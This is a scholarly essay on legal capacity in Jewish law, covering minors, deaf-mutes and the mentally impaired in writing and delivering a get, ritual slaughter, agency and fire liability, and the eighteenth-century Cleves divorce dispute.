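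Medieval scholars explained the variety differently. The Rosh held that thirteen had always been the accepted age of puberty. The Tosafists thought that people in earlier eras may have matured as young as nine or ten, so the rule could stay the same while the age changed. Gilat's explanation fits the Tosefta better, since a child can hold a palm branch long before any plausible age of puberty. But fixed ages also appear early. The Mishnah already has them for vows, and one of its sages, Judah ben Tema, names thirteen as the age for the commandments in general.

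Age probably became the usual test of adulthood partly because examining every child is awkward. Another mishnah makes two pubic hairs the sign that a child is bound by every commandment, but Rava allowed people to presume that a girl who has reached the right age has the signs of puberty. Raskin, in *Halachic Status of Children's Vows*, writes that communities still rely on this presumption for rabbinic duties such as communal prayer, but must verify the signs for matters of Torah law, such as whether a young man may write tefillin.

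Once age determined who is bound by the commandments, the older lists came to be used for training children. Israel Zvi Gilat's *Halakhic changes in the interpretation of the commandment to educate a child* shows that the duty to train children in the commandments has also changed over time. In early law it meant encouraging a child to keep each commandment as soon as he was physically able. Two versions of an early commentary on Exodus differ on whose duty this is. In one, a minor who can look after tefillin is himself obliged to wear them, while in the other an adult should make him a pair, which lets the child practise for years before he has any obligation himself.

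Training can also give a child some standing in the community. Three men who eat together say grace as a group, and Caro allowed a boy to count as the third if he was old enough to trade. Daf Notes reports that one later authority put the age at nine or ten, and another put it as low as six if the boy understands whom he is blessing.

A boy who neither hears nor speaks (a cheresh) would gain no new legal standing at thirteen, even if he could tell a nut from a pebble when he was younger. Other children's incapacity ends when they grow up, and the law takes this into account. The rabbis created a marriage under rabbinic law for the cheresh but not for a minor boy, because the minor will be able to marry as an adult. A guardian must return orphans' property to them when they reach adulthood. If their father appointed him, he must also swear that he has kept nothing for himself, but a guardian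 appointed by a court does not have to swear. Abba Shaul, in the mishnah translated by Sefaria, held the opposite view on who must swear.

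## Acts that count when a competent adult supervises

A seven-year-old who buys bread relies on his own understanding of what he is doing. The rabbis also gave legal effect to some acts by people with no da'at, provided a competent adult supervises. Under supervision, a shoteh can validly slaughter a sheep for food. He can also write at least part of a bill of divorce, but he cannot deliver it to the wife. Whether supervision helps depends on what mental state the act requires and whether another person can supply it.

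### Writing a bill of divorce

A get must be prepared for the sake of the woman being divorced, so a husband cannot use a ready-made one. The rabbis derived this rule from the words "And he writes her" in Deuteronomy 24:1. Yet *Mishnayos Gittin Perek 2 Mishnah 5* lets anyone write a get, even a cheresh, a shoteh or a minor. A wife may write her own and hand it to her husband so that he can give it back to her. The mishnah's reason is that the people who sign a get make it valid, so it does not matter who wrote it.

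The rabbis of the Talmud objected that people without da'at cannot write anything for a particular woman's sake. Rav Huna answered that they can if an adult stands over them. Rav Nahman asked whether a gentile could then write a get with a Jew standing over him, since an early source disqualifies the gentile. Rav Huna replied that a gentile "acts based on his own will" (Sefaria's translation). Because he is competent, he will write with his own purpose in mind, whereas a cheresh, a shoteh or a minor will follow the adult's instructions. Their lack of da'at, which disqualifies them almost everywhere else, makes them more suitable for this task than a competent gentile.

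Rav Nahman then withdrew his objection and offered an explanation that does not depend on a supervisor. Rabbi Meir had held that the witnesses who sign a get bring about the divorce, so only the signing must be for the wife's sake. Rav Nahman said that by this reasoning a husband could even use a get he found on a rubbish heap, if the names matched and witnesses then signed it for him. Rabbi Elazar held that the witnesses who see the husband hand over the get bring about the divorce, and that the writing itself must be for the wife's sake.

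Shmuel reconciled the mishnah with Rabbi Elazar's stricter rule by limiting what the three may write. They may copy out the standard wording but must leave blank the names, the date and the sentence that permits the wife to marry any man. A competent person fills these in.

Supervision is only one of three explanations, and the other two do not require it. The commentary in *Mishnayos Gittin* requires both that an adult tell the writer whom the get is for and that the writer write only the standard wording. It is hard to see what the instruction adds if that wording needs no particular intention.

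Rav Huna's answer still interested later scholars because it seems to let one person's intention complete another person's act. *Who is Qualified to Draft a Get Lishma?*, a lesson from the Israeli rabbinical college Yeshivat Har Etzion, gives two medieval accounts of how this works. In one, the Tosafists thought the adult only instructs the child. Once the child knows which couple the get is for, he can keep them in mind, so he supplies both the writing and the intention.

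Two details count against the view that instruction is enough. First, the Babylonian Talmud requires an adult, although a clever child could instruct a less clever one. The Jerusalem Talmud, the shorter Talmud compiled in the Land of Israel, speaks instead of a *pikeach* standing over the writer. Second, Rav Huna required the adult to be present during the writing, although an instructor could explain everything beforehand and leave.

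Jonah of Gerona, a thirteenth-century Spanish rabbi, reasoned that because a husband can appoint an agent to write the get, he can also make a looser arrangement with someone who is not fit to be an agent. On one later reading of Jonah, the child writes the document while the adult supplies the intention. This explains why the adult must be present, but it raises the question of how one person's intention can affect another person's writing. The answer would have to be that the intention gives the document its legal status and need not come from the writer.

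Chaim Soloveitchik (1853–1918), a Lithuanian Talmudist, sided with the Tosafists. He distinguished *kavana*, awareness of what one is doing, from da'at in a strict sense, which is the will that creates a new legal state such as a marriage. A child can have kavana but not da'at, and writing a get needs only kavana. His main example was halitza, in which the widow and her brother-in-law perform set actions and her freedom follows automatically.

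*Yevamos Daf 104*, a summary of the Talmud's discussion of halitza, distinguishes the two kinds of act by whether a person can postpone the effect. A man can betroth a woman with the betrothal taking effect in a month, because his will controls the result. Nobody can slaughter an animal and postpone the effect. When a person's will controls the result, a court cannot supply that will for him. Judges can guide a cheresh through writing a get, but they cannot supply the da'at he would need to give one or to marry.

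A cheresh cannot perform halitza, because the ceremony is only for people able to recite its verses. The Tosafists inferred that his lack of da'at would not have stopped him, since the court could have told him what to intend. The Spanish authority Solomon ibn Adret, called the Rashba, disagreed, holding that lack of da'at alone invalidates his halitza. In the nineteenth century, the Hungarian rabbi Moses Schick used the rules about supervision to argue against relying on speech that deaf pupils had learned from teachers.

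### Slaughtering an animal

Meat is kosher only if someone has slaughtered the animal properly. The first mishnah of tractate Hullin, as Sefaria translates it, allows everyone to slaughter except a cheresh, a shoteh or a minor, "lest they ruin their slaughter". But if one of them slaughters an animal while others watch, the meat is kosher.

The onlookers only have to confirm that the cut was good; they don't supply intention. Rava identified Rabbi Natan as the early sage who thought that slaughter requires no intention. In Rabbi Natan's case, a man throws a knife to stick it in a wall, and the knife slaughters an animal on its way. Rabbi Natan allowed the meat and his colleagues forbade it, but Oshaya, who passed on the dispute, ruled as Rabbi Natan did. The rabbis added that the knife bounced off the wall and cut the throat again on its way back, because a single stroke would not have been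 enough. If this accidental slaughter is valid, then slaughter by a child is certainly valid when adults watch him.

Rava concluded that nobody should give any of the three an animal to slaughter, even under supervision, because the mishnah's concern is "lest they ruin" the slaughter rather than "lest they have ruined" it. If one of them has already slaughtered an animal, the meat can still be permitted if a competent adult was watching.

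The Tosafists compared these onlookers with the adult who stands over the writer of a get. They held that the onlookers could not have helped if slaughter had required intention, because they only watch and do not tell the child what to intend. The adult supervising the get gives that instruction, whereas the onlookers only check the slaughter.

These rules treat slaughter by a gentile more strictly than slaughter by a shoteh. According to the next mishnah in Sefaria, an animal that a gentile slaughters is a carcass, which Jews may not eat, however intelligent or skilled with a knife he is. Since slaughter needs no intention, his da'at cannot explain the difference. Belonging to the people whom the dietary laws bind seems to matter more here than having a sound mind.

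### Nutshells, sacrifices and dew

Some acts by a cheresh, a shoteh or a minor count with no adult present. Mishnah Kelim 17:15 gives an example from the laws of ritual purity. A vessel can become impure, but an ordinary nutshell cannot, because it is not a vessel. An adult can turn a shell into a vessel just by deciding to use it as one. Children make a vessel if they hollow out an acorn, a pomegranate or a nut to measure earth, or fix it to a pair of scales, but not if they only plan to do so. The mishnah's explanation is that all three classes of people "have" deeds but do not "have" thought.

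The distinction is easy to apply to a hollow nut, because anyone can see what the children have done to it. Rabbi Yohanan raised a harder question, whether a minor's thought has legal effect. His student Rabbi Ami found this puzzling, since the mishnah about the nuts had already answered it. Rabbi Hiyya bar Abba explained that Rabbi Yohanan was asking about thought that is visible through what the minor does, because thought alone has no effect.

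The example concerns a sacrifice. Shmuel and Rav Huna derived from Leviticus that an offering is invalid if the person who slaughtered it did so without meaning to. Priests slaughtered burnt offerings on the north side of the Temple courtyard. Suppose a minor leads an animal intended for a burnt offering from the south side to the north and slaughters it there. He may have moved it because he knew it was a burnt offering, or because he could find no space in the south. According to Hadran's *Chullin 13*, his action suggests his intention but does not fully prove it.

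Rabbi Ami replied that Rabbi Yohanan had already settled this too, in a case about dew. Harvested produce can become ritually impure only after one of seven liquids has wet it and the owner was pleased. If a man carries produce up to his roof to protect it from insects and dew falls on it, it stays immune unless he also wanted the dew. If a cheresh, a shoteh or a minor carries it up, it stays immune even if he wanted the dew, because his wish is only a thought. But Rabbi Yohanan held that his wish counts if he turns the produce over on the roof.

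Mishnah Yomit's *Machshava of a Katan* explains the difference between the two movements. Someone might carry fruit to a roof for several reasons, so the trip reveals little about the purpose. Turning the fruit so that every side gets wet makes the purpose plain. By this standard, the minor's act of leading an animal northward is somewhere in between, which may be why the rabbis chose it as the test.

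The remaining question was whether a minor's thought, when visible through his deeds, has effect under Torah law or only under rabbinic law. In Rav Nahman bar Yitzhak's version of the conversation, Rabbi Yohanan answered this himself. He said that a minor's deeds count even under Torah law, while his thought alone does not count even under rabbinic law. Thought visible through his deeds counts under rabbinic law but not under Torah law.

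On that answer, the minor's walk across the courtyard would presumably not be enough for a burnt offering, which Torah law governs. The produce does become susceptible to impurity, because the rabbis were free to add a stringency. Visible thought was thus first a reason for caution about damp fruit. It later helped deaf people more significantly, when Ovadia Yosef, a twentieth-century Israeli chief rabbi, relied on it in ruling on their standing.

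Supervision could not have changed the result in any of these cases. A child's act of hollowing out a nut counts without an adult's help, and if the child only intends to hollow one out, there is no act for an adult to approve.

### Why none of them can deliver the get

The mishnah that allows a cheresh, a shoteh and a minor to write a get bars them from bringing it to the wife as the husband's agent, even though carrying a document takes less skill than writing one. It also bars a blind person and a gentile from bringing it. In the passage translated in OU Torah's *Who May Serve as an Agent for a Get?*, Maimonides added that if a cheresh, a shoteh or a minor delivers or accepts a get as an agent, there is no divorce.

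According to the Talmud, deaf, mentally incapacitated and minor persons cannot deliver a get (bill of divorce) because they lack da'at (understanding). An agent needs da'at when he accepts the task and when he completes it, but not in between. A boy who receives the get from the husband therefore cannot deliver it, even if he comes of age before he reaches the wife. But a competent man who loses his hearing and speech on the road can still deliver it if he recovers before he arrives.

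The rabbis found the blind agent's disqualification harder to explain, because he clearly has da'at. Rav Sheshet suggested that he does not know who is giving him the get or whom he is giving it to. Rav Joseph answered that husbands recognise their wives by voice in the dark. He restricted the ban to a get from abroad, where the agent must declare that he saw the scribe write it and the witnesses sign it. A man who saw this and then went blind can therefore still deliver the get. Rav Ashi found support in the mishnah's wording, which requires da'at, rather than general fitness, at the beginning and the end.

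If da'at mattered only because the agent must know what he is handing over, a boy who comes of age before he delivers the get should qualify. Taragin, in *Non-Jews and Minors as Agents in the Delivery of a Get*, uses this case to ask what an appointment does. One approach comes from the *Mishneh La-Melekh*, a commentary on Maimonides' code. It holds that a husband whose wife is a shotah cannot appoint an agent now to divorce her after she recovers, because he cannot yet divorce her himself. On this view, appointing an agent gives him a power, and nobody can receive a power he cannot use at the time.

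Two medieval authorities, Isaiah di Trani and Abraham ben David of Posquières, explained the rule through the words "you also" in Numbers 18:28, which teach that an agent must resemble the person who sends him. Someone without da'at is too unlike a competent adult to act as his agent. The rabbis had used the same verse to exclude gentiles as agents. Taragin points out that if resemblance is the test, one gentile might still be able to act as another's agent.

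Both explanations treat the agent as more than a courier. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Relationship between Principal and Agent* contrasts an agent who is the sender's puppet with one who takes over the whole legal procedure. Meir Simcha of Dvinsk (1843–1926), who developed the second idea, asked what happens if a husband becomes a shoteh after sending the get. If the agent is a puppet, the divorce ought to fail because it still needs the husband's mind, but if the agent has taken over the procedure, the agent's own da'at may be enough. The strict rule about the boy on the road fits the second idea better, since a puppet would not need da'at. The same contrast matters to writers who ask whether a machine could be an agent.

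According to Hadran's *Kiddushin 42*, the rabbis considered deriving the law of agency from the tribal princes who took possession of the Land of Israel for their people. They rejected the idea because some of those people were children, and minors cannot appoint agents. Instead, the princes became the model for the guardian whom a court appoints when orphans divide their father's estate. The guardian may even accept a temporary loss for the orphans if they will benefit in the end.

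### Who answers for the fire

The rabbis held that the legal status of a person's agent "is like that of himself", so in ordinary matters the agent's act counts as the sender's. Wrongdoing is an exception. If a man sends a competent adult to commit a sin, only the agent is responsible. The rabbis asked whose words a person should obey when a master and his student disagree. God is the master here, so the agent should have refused. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *A Shaliach for an Aveira*, the Tosafists added that the sender may not have been serious, since he knew the agent would probably not listen. The exception does not cover a few offences. For example, if an agent uses Temple property exactly as the sender told him to, the sender is liable.

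These reasons assume an agent who knows right from wrong, and a small child with a burning stick may not. Under the mishnah in Posen Library's *Mishnah Bava Kamma*, a person who causes a fire through a cheresh, a shoteh or a minor is "exempt from human law but liable under the law of heaven". If he causes it through a competent person, that person is liable. In the first case, no court will make the sender pay, though he still has a duty to make good the damage. The cheresh, shoteh and minor never owe damages, so the owner of a burnt field has nobody to sue. The result in court can be the same when wind fans a fire, because the mishnah then exempts everyone, though the Rashba did not apply this exemption to ordinary winds.

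A debate in Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Metzia Daf 10b* seems at first to make the sender liable after all. The rabbis were discussing a thief who is liable for theft because the stolen animal is in his courtyard, even if he never touched it. If the courtyard acts as his agent, this looks like agency for wrongdoing. Ravina answered that the sender escapes liability only when the agent is himself subject to liability for the wrong, and a courtyard is not, so its owner must pay. Someone objected that a married woman or a slave has no money to pay for a theft. The reply was that both are still liable and must pay if the woman is later divorced or the slave is freed.

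Rav Samma answered instead that the sender escapes liability only when the agent could have refused. A courtyard cannot refuse what people put in it, so its owner remains liable.

The two views give different results when a priest, who may not marry a divorced woman, sends an ordinary Israelite to betroth one for him. Ravina would hold the priest liable because the Israelite may marry such a woman himself, while Rav Samma would not because the Israelite could have refused. The rabbis gave a second example, a man who asks a woman to round off the hair at a boy's temples. The Torah forbids this to men but not to women. Again, the man is liable on Ravina's view but not on Rav Samma's.

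The Tosafists applied Rav Samma's test to a thief who tells a watchman to fetch an ox from a certain house without mentioning that it belongs to someone else. The watchman could have declined, but he did not know he was stealing, so the Tosafists compared him to the courtyard. On this reading, a person has a real option to refuse only if he knows what he is doing.

Under Ravina's test, a man who sends fire with a cheresh should pay, since the cheresh is not subject to liability. The Tosafists resolved this conflict with the mishnah by answering that a cheresh, a mentally incapacitated person and a minor cannot be agents at all. On their reading, Ravina and Rav Samma disagreed only about when a sender is liable for a capable agent's wrongdoing. But a man who tells a child to burn down his neighbour's barn would then not be liable in court, because he picked someone too young to be his agent.

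Yom Tov of Seville, the Spanish commentator called the Ritva, avoided that result. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Setting a Fire Loose; Fanning a Fire Together with the Wind* quotes his suggestion that the sender in the mishnah only put something burning in the child's hands and never told the child to do any damage. This implies that if the sender had told the child to set the fire, the sender would have to pay. The Ritva's reading is fairer, but it fits the text less well. The rabbis explained the competent messenger's liability by the rule against agency for sin, which makes sense only if the sender told him to burn something. The Ritva therefore has to assume that the sender instructed the competent messenger but not the child, although the mishnah describes both in the same terms.

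Even without agency, the sender might be liable for carelessness, depending on what he handed over. In Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Kamma Daf 22b*, Resh Lakish reported that the exemption covers only a coal, which the cheresh then fanned into a flame, and that someone who hands over an open flame must pay because the damage is predictable. Rabbi Yohanan exempted the sender even for a flame, because he held that the cheresh's handling causes the fire. In his view, the sender must pay only if he supplied chopped wood, kindling and a lamp together.

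This stems from a disagreement about why people must pay for damage done by fire. Resh Lakish classed a fire as a man's property, like his ox, and a man who leaves his ox with a cheresh, a shoteh or a minor must pay for the damage it does. Rabbi Yohanan compared a fire to an arrow that a man has shot, so when a cheresh carries the flame to the haystack, the fire counts as the cheresh's own act.

Rashi explained the exemption for the coal in two ways. The first is that the owner was not very careless, because a coal left alone goes out and so he had no reason to expect anyone to fan it. The second is that he had nothing dangerous to guard, because a coal becomes a hazard only through the cheresh.

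Commentators also disagreed about the flame. One medieval view was that a child keeps some watch over a flame, so handing it to him is less negligent than it looks. Yeshivat Har Etzion thinks Rabbi Yohanan's words fit better with the idea that the cheresh's own action comes between the sender and the damage. Even a person who lacks understanding "is not an instrument in someone else's hand". This reading gives the cheresh an independence he has almost nowhere else in the law, though it mainly benefits the sender. Maimonides ruled more narrowly that the sender is exempt for a coal but must pay for a flame, because the sender's own deed caused the damage.

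## The disputed divorce at Cleves, 1766-67

The rules about who may write or deliver a get depend on being able to tell who is a shoteh. In August 1766 a young man from Mannheim divorced his wife about two weeks after their wedding, and rabbis from Amsterdam to Brody spent the next two years arguing over whether he had been of sound mind. If he was a shoteh, the divorce was void and she was still married to him. To decide, the rabbis had the Talmud's short list of signs and Maimonides' much broader definition.

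### Signs of an unsound mind

In the passage from tractate Hagigah translated in Posen Library's *The Babylonian Talmud on Mental Impairment*, a shoteh is someone who goes out alone at night, spends the night in a graveyard and tears his clothes. Rav Huna held that a person must do all three, while Rabbi Yohanan held that any one is enough. Both had in mind someone who does these things in a deranged way, but Rav Huna thought a single act might still have an explanation. A man could sleep in a graveyard to attract a spirit, or tear his clothes because he is lost in thought. Once he does all three, he resembles an ox that has gored an ox, a donkey and a camel, whose owner must then regard it as a danger to every animal.

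A second early tradition defines the shoteh as someone who destroys whatever people give him. According to Jewish Link, Rav Pappa thought Rav Huna would have changed his mind if he had heard it, presumably because nobody destroys everything for a good reason. In the Jerusalem Talmud, translated in Posen Library's *The Palestinian Talmud on Mental Impairment*, Rabbi Avin, by contrast, agreed with Rabbi Yohanan that one sign is enough but made an exception of this one, because even a severely impaired person does not destroy everything he receives.

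Jewish law follows Rabbi Yohanan, provided the person behaves this way regularly, according to *The Capacity of a Mentally Retarded Person to Consent* (Pollack, Harcsztark and colleagues, 2000), a comparison of American and Jewish law. Maimonides went well beyond the list and treated constant confusion about even one subject as enough. In the next paragraph of *Edut Chapter 9*, he added a separate group, the extremely simple-minded (*peti*), who do not notice when two things contradict each other and cannot follow a matter as ordinary people do.

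Some people are lucid only at times, and the rabbis considered whether this could also be true of the cheresh. Maimonides barred an epileptic from testifying during a seizure but accepted him when he was well, even if his seizures came at no fixed time. He excluded epileptics who stay confused between seizures, and told courts to think hard before accepting any epileptic's testimony. The same principle applies to business, and CCAR's *Jewish Law and the Insane*, a responsum from the American association of Reform rabbis, cites the *Shulhan Arukh* for the rule that whatever a person does in a lucid interval is valid.

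A husband's state of mind matters most when he orders the scribe to write the get. In Sefaria's *Shulchan Arukh, Even HaEzer 121*, Caro ruled that if a husband gives the order in a fit of melancholy, nobody may act on it even after he recovers. If he was well when he gave the order and then fell ill, the court waits until he recovers. Isserles added that the court may then write and deliver the get on the original order, even if the husband protested during his illness.

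### Two weeks of marriage

The groom, Isaac, came from Mannheim and was the son of Eliezer Neiberg. The bride, Leah, came from Bonn, and her father was Jacob Guenzhausen. They married on 8 Elul 5526, in mid-August 1766. Jewish Virtual Library's *Cleves Get*, an entry from the *Encyclopaedia Judaica*, outlines what followed. Holland (2025), in *260 Years After the Get from Cleves*, a three-part history from an Orthodox weekly, gives far more detail. Much of that detail probably comes from Simeon Copenhagen, who travelled with the couple and later published a book about the divorce. He was not a neutral witness, since he was related to the bride and had helped to arrange the divorce.

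On the Sabbath after the wedding, guests came to escort Isaac to synagogue. When he did not answer, they broke down his door and found the room empty. He had left with 94 gold crowns from the dowry. Searchers found him in a nearby village, in a Jew's house according to Holland and a non-Jew's according to Jewish Virtual Library. He told them he had allowed himself to break the Sabbath because his limbs had trembled and he had suddenly feared for his life. So he knew, whatever his state of mind, that danger to life overrides the Sabbath.

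His behaviour over the next few days was uneven. He fainted from shame when he got back to Mannheim. He swore to the duke that he would deceive nobody, then told Leah that the oath was false because he had already deceived her. At an inn near Mainz he flew into a rage when a woman asked in his hearing whether he was the man who had run away. By the following Sabbath he seemed well again.

That evening Isaac told Copenhagen that he did not find Leah attractive and wanted a divorce. He said his main reason was that he had to leave Germany at once or lose his life, and that he could not explain why. If he simply fled, Leah would become an *agunah*, a woman who cannot remarry because her absent husband has not divorced her.

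They chose Cleves, near the Dutch border, because it lay on Isaac's way to England. Israel Lipschuetz, the rabbi there, spent three hours discussing the divorce and the money with the party. Isaac insisted that he was a dead man if he went back to Mannheim, and one of the travellers from Bonn said he knew the reason and the danger was real. Lipschuetz did not yet know that Isaac had run away after the wedding. His court arranged the get and drew up a record, which Isaac also signed, in case his father later alleged a trick. In Holland's translation, the record is dated Tuesday, 21 Elul, while Jewish Virtual Library dates the divorce to the 22nd. When Leah turned her face away at their parting, Isaac laughed and promised presents to the sons she would have with another man.

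### Frankfurt against almost everyone

Isaac's father suspected Leah's relatives of staging the divorce to get the dowry, and complained to Tevele Hess, the rabbi of Mannheim. Hess found that nobody had forced Isaac to divorce, but that Isaac had not been of sound mind. In a letter quoted in the second part of the history (Holland, 2026), Hess attributed the talk of danger to "paranoia and melancholy" and doubted that Isaac could have recovered so quickly.

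Hess asked the more prestigious court of Frankfurt to confirm his ruling. Its head was Abraham of Lissau, known as Abraham Abish, but another judge, Nathan Maas, was the driving force. In September 1766, before hearing Lipschuetz's side, the court wrote to him that the get was void and that he must declare Leah a married woman. Lipschuetz replied that he would have arranged the get even if he had known about Mannheim, because Isaac had talked sensibly throughout. The court then heard witnesses for three weeks and settled on a weaker finding, that Leah was doubtfully divorced. She still could not remarry without the court's written permission.

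Both sides appealed to the leading rabbis of the time, nearly all of whom supported Lipschuetz. They included Jacob Emden in Altona, Aryeh Leib Ginsburg in Metz, Isaac Horowitz in Hamburg and Ezekiel Landau in Prague. Joseph Steinhardt of Fürth, whom Hess had asked for support, also upheld the divorce. Saul Loewenstamm of Amsterdam waited until he had heard from his nephew, a rabbi in London, where Isaac was now living. This was a sensible precaution, although Isaac could have been sane in London and still have been ill when he gave the divorce at Cleves.

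The sources contradict each other about two rabbis, Naphtali Hirsch Katzenellenbogen of the Palatinate and his brother Eliezer of Haguenau. Jewish Virtual Library lists both as supporters of Lipschuetz. Holland reports that they sided with Hess and went further than Frankfurt, declaring that Leah was certainly still married.

### Was Isaac's conduct strange enough?

Besides his flight, Isaac's critics cited his divorce so soon after an expensive wedding, his secrecy towards his father and the large sum he gave up for Leah's benefit (Holland, 2026, the third part of the history). His defenders had an explanation for each, and argued that none of it, however odd, made him a shoteh.

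That argument is easiest to make if the Talmud's list is complete. Two medieval authorities, Simha of Speyer and Avigdor Katz, held that only the listed signs can make a person who otherwise seems sound a shoteh. Maimonides plainly disagreed. Chaim Soloveitchik explained that the rabbis had reason to give even an incomplete list, because each sign stands for a type of disorder. Sleeping among graves is an example of depressive behaviour, and tearing clothes is an example of manic behaviour.

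Pollack and colleagues test the two views on a man described by Moshe Feinstein, a leading American authority of the twentieth century. The man believed he was the Messiah, preached to passers-by from trees and sometimes walked naked through the streets, but was lucid about other matters. Under the narrow reading he is legally sane, since he neither slept in graveyards nor tore his clothes. This makes it hard to accept the list as complete.

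The rabbis who upheld the Cleves divorce could take a middle position. Farbstein (2020), in *Psychiatry and Halacha*, explains that authorities used the Talmud's list as a measure of severity, so other conduct counts if it is at least as deranged as its examples. They decided that a man with a groundless fear is not a shoteh unless the fear makes him act abnormally, and that moving to another country is not abnormal enough. Landau likewise held that a delusion must affect what a person does. If it shows only in his speech and he talks rationally about everything else, he is not a shoteh.

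A later responsum in the collection *Beit Yitzhak* applied this to a man who believed that demons were inciting him to say wicked things. Every so often he recited a blessing to defy them. The rabbi who examined him remarked that anybody can have strange ideas, and let him divorce his wife, partly because his illness showed only in what he said.

This standard suits Isaac's case well, because leaving the country is reasonable if your life is in danger. Frankfurt's view required his fear to be a delusion, and his refusal to explain it is weak evidence of that, because a man hiding a crime or a debt would also have refused. But the one person who vouched for the danger had come with the bride's party, and did not tell the court what the danger was.

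### Unsound in one matter only

Even if the fear was a delusion, Isaac still spoke sensibly about the divorce, the money and his wife's future. Rabbis had long disagreed about people whose confusion was limited in this way. About seven hundred years ago, Mordechai Kimchi described a man in Provence who believed there were men inside his stomach. He would not eat meat, drink wine or sleep in a bed for fear of them, but was intelligent about everything else. The rabbis of Provence ruled that he could not divorce his wife.

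Farbstein finds two possible reasons for this strict view. The first is that nobody can see what is going on in the man's mind, so even his sensible remarks may come from a confused thought. The second is a matter of definition. Yom Tov Lipman Heilpern, a nineteenth-century rabbi in Bialystok, wrote that someone whose mind is sometimes confused about one thing does not count as sane in the laws of the Torah. If he is right, there is no point in examining the man, because even proof that he understands a divorce would not make him legally sane.

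The Tosafists were more lenient. They wrote that a person who is a shoteh in one respect must be presumed a shoteh in all, and later authorities took "presumed" to mean that an examination could show otherwise. Maimonides gave his apparently stricter definition of the shoteh in his laws of testimony, so Feinstein and others argued that he required a fully sound mind only for testimony and the duty to keep the commandments. On this reading, a court could judge a sale or a divorce separately. His treatment of epileptics gives this reading some support. He accepted a mind that was sound only part of the time, so it would be odd if he had refused on principle to accept one that was sound on most subjects.

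Landau had a bolder argument, which would have made the divorce valid even if Isaac was a shoteh. He held that a person needs to understand only the act he is performing, not its long-term consequences. Pollack and colleagues give the example of a man who hands five dollars to everyone who passes him in the street. On Landau's view his gifts are valid because he knows he is giving money away, even though he does not realise he will soon have none.

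Landau relied on the Tosafists' comments about the shoteh who writes a get while an adult instructs him. But writing a get is very different from giving one, which a husband must do by his own will. The law of drunkenness supports Landau better. Maimonides upheld a very drunk man's marriage, even if he would never have married sober, unless he was too drunk to know what he was doing. Most authorities did not accept Landau's argument about the shoteh, but the case for the Cleves divorce did not depend on it.

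### Who had to prove what

Rabbinical courts do not normally check whether a man is sane before he divorces. In a responsum that Lau cites, Feinstein explained that if everyone around a person treats him as normal, the court does too. Under this rule, the Frankfurt court had to prove that Isaac was a shoteh. Hess in effect reversed the burden of proof. He took Isaac's flight in Mannheim as proof of illness and asked who could show that he had recovered ten days later.

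The Tosafists' presumption would support Hess only if Isaac's flight was a sign of madness, since otherwise he had no illness to recover from. If the flight was a sign of madness, Lipschuetz's three hours with him are weaker evidence of sanity than they seem, because Lipschuetz did not know he had any reason to look for symptoms.

Landau complained that the Frankfurt court had not proved anything in a form others could check. It kept its evidence and reasoning to itself and wrote that it had no need to consult other scholars. As Holland recounts, Landau objected that neither side had accepted the court as its judge and that the Jews of Bonn were not under its authority. The court had heard witnesses in Leah's absence, and those from Bonn contradicted one another. Maas also had a family connection to Isaac's father. Landau worried most that if the Frankfurt court could cast doubt on a divorce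 without giving reasons, less competent courts would do the same, and no divorced woman would be safe. He cited Rabbenu Tam's twelfth-century ban on casting doubt on a get after it had been given.

Isaac returned to Mannheim in March 1767, at Frankfurt's urging. A second get could then have settled Leah's position, if the judges had thought him well enough to give one, but the quarrel became one about authority. In February 1768, after ten scholars in Brody had written in support of Lipschuetz, the Frankfurt rabbis publicly burned their letter in the synagogue courtyard. Abraham Abish died that autumn. Without him, the other judges could not hold out against so many scholars, and the dispute faded.

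According to Jewish Virtual Library, Isaac and Leah eventually remarried. They left out the wedding blessings in deference to Abraham Abish's opinion, and Isaac declared, "with this ring you are still married to me". The wording was clever because it worked whether or not they had been divorced. Holland doubts the story. Copenhagen and Lipschuetz had both published books on the affair by 1770 without mentioning a remarriage. Rabbis who thought the divorce valid would also have objected to leaving out the blessings, because a bride is forbidden to her husband without them. The omission from both books is good evidence against an early remarriage, but it does not rule out one after 1770.

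### Simple-minded people

Nobody at Cleves doubted Isaac's intelligence. People with intellectual disabilities face a different difficulty, and Lau argues that treating them as shotim (the plural of shoteh) has wronged both groups. Joshua Falk, a Polish commentator on the *Shulhan Arukh* who died in 1614, is the early authority for separating the two. He wrote that a shoteh is confused about some matter but may be as intelligent as anyone about the rest, whereas a peti is not confused about anything but understands nothing as fully as other people do. He concluded that a peti may not testify but is not otherwise a shoteh. Other authorities read Maimonides as treating a peti as a shoteh for every purpose.

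Joseph di Trani (1568–1639) gave a good reason for limiting the rule to testimony. He had to decide whether a man who could not speak and was "not very bright" could perform halitza with his brother's widow. The man could shop in the market and follow instructions. Di Trani reasoned that a witness has to report a past event, and a peti may confuse what he saw with what he imagined. But in a marriage, a divorce or a sale, the court can explain the matter at the time and check whether he understands it.

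Joseph Colon, a fifteenth-century rabbi in northern Italy, went further in a similar case. The young man kept his clothes clean, remembered that his money was in his strongbox and saw a chance of profit in two pieces of leather that a gentile was selling. His rabbi presented these facts as the opposite of the signs in Hagigah. Colon observed that some people understand quickly and others slowly, and that nobody can say at what point a slow mind becomes an incompetent one. He considered the Talmud's list the only workable boundary, and this man showed none of its signs. The short list is a poor test of madness, but in this case it kept the man's legal capacity from depending on a judge's opinion of his intelligence.

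Lau takes Colon to mean that the burden of proof lies on anyone who would deny a person with an intellectual disability his legal powers. He credits the idea to Reuven Feuerstein, an Israeli professor. At a conference on whether such people may marry, Feuerstein told the rabbis that they were discussing natural human rights. Colon himself argued from the lack of a clear boundary, but his argument has much the same effect in practice.

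Other rabbis measured adults against the stages of childhood. In medieval Germany, a rabbi named Simha wanted to help a man whose wife had lost her reason after their child died. He proposed that she could receive a get if she could hold on to it as a piece of paper, the level of understanding of a child who passes the test of the pebble and the nut. Eliezer ben Joel Halevi refused to join him. He required an understanding of business, and he cited the Talmud's reason for forbidding such divorces, that men might take advantage of a woman with neither a sound mind nor a husband. The husband therefore had to stay married to protect her.

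Heilpern judged people of limited understanding act by act, allowing them the acts they could grasp. He was asked about a man who could not count and whose speech even his acquaintances found hard to follow. The man's wife had taken him to a town where nobody knew him and taught him to answer "yes" when the rabbis asked if he wanted a divorce. Then she left him and married someone else. Heilpern ruled that the first marriage was valid, because the man knew from the market that people can acquire things with money, and that the divorce was void, because he had no idea what a get does. Heilpern did not extend this approach to disturbed minds, and in the same responsum he refused to call a man sane if his mind was sometimes confused about a single matter.

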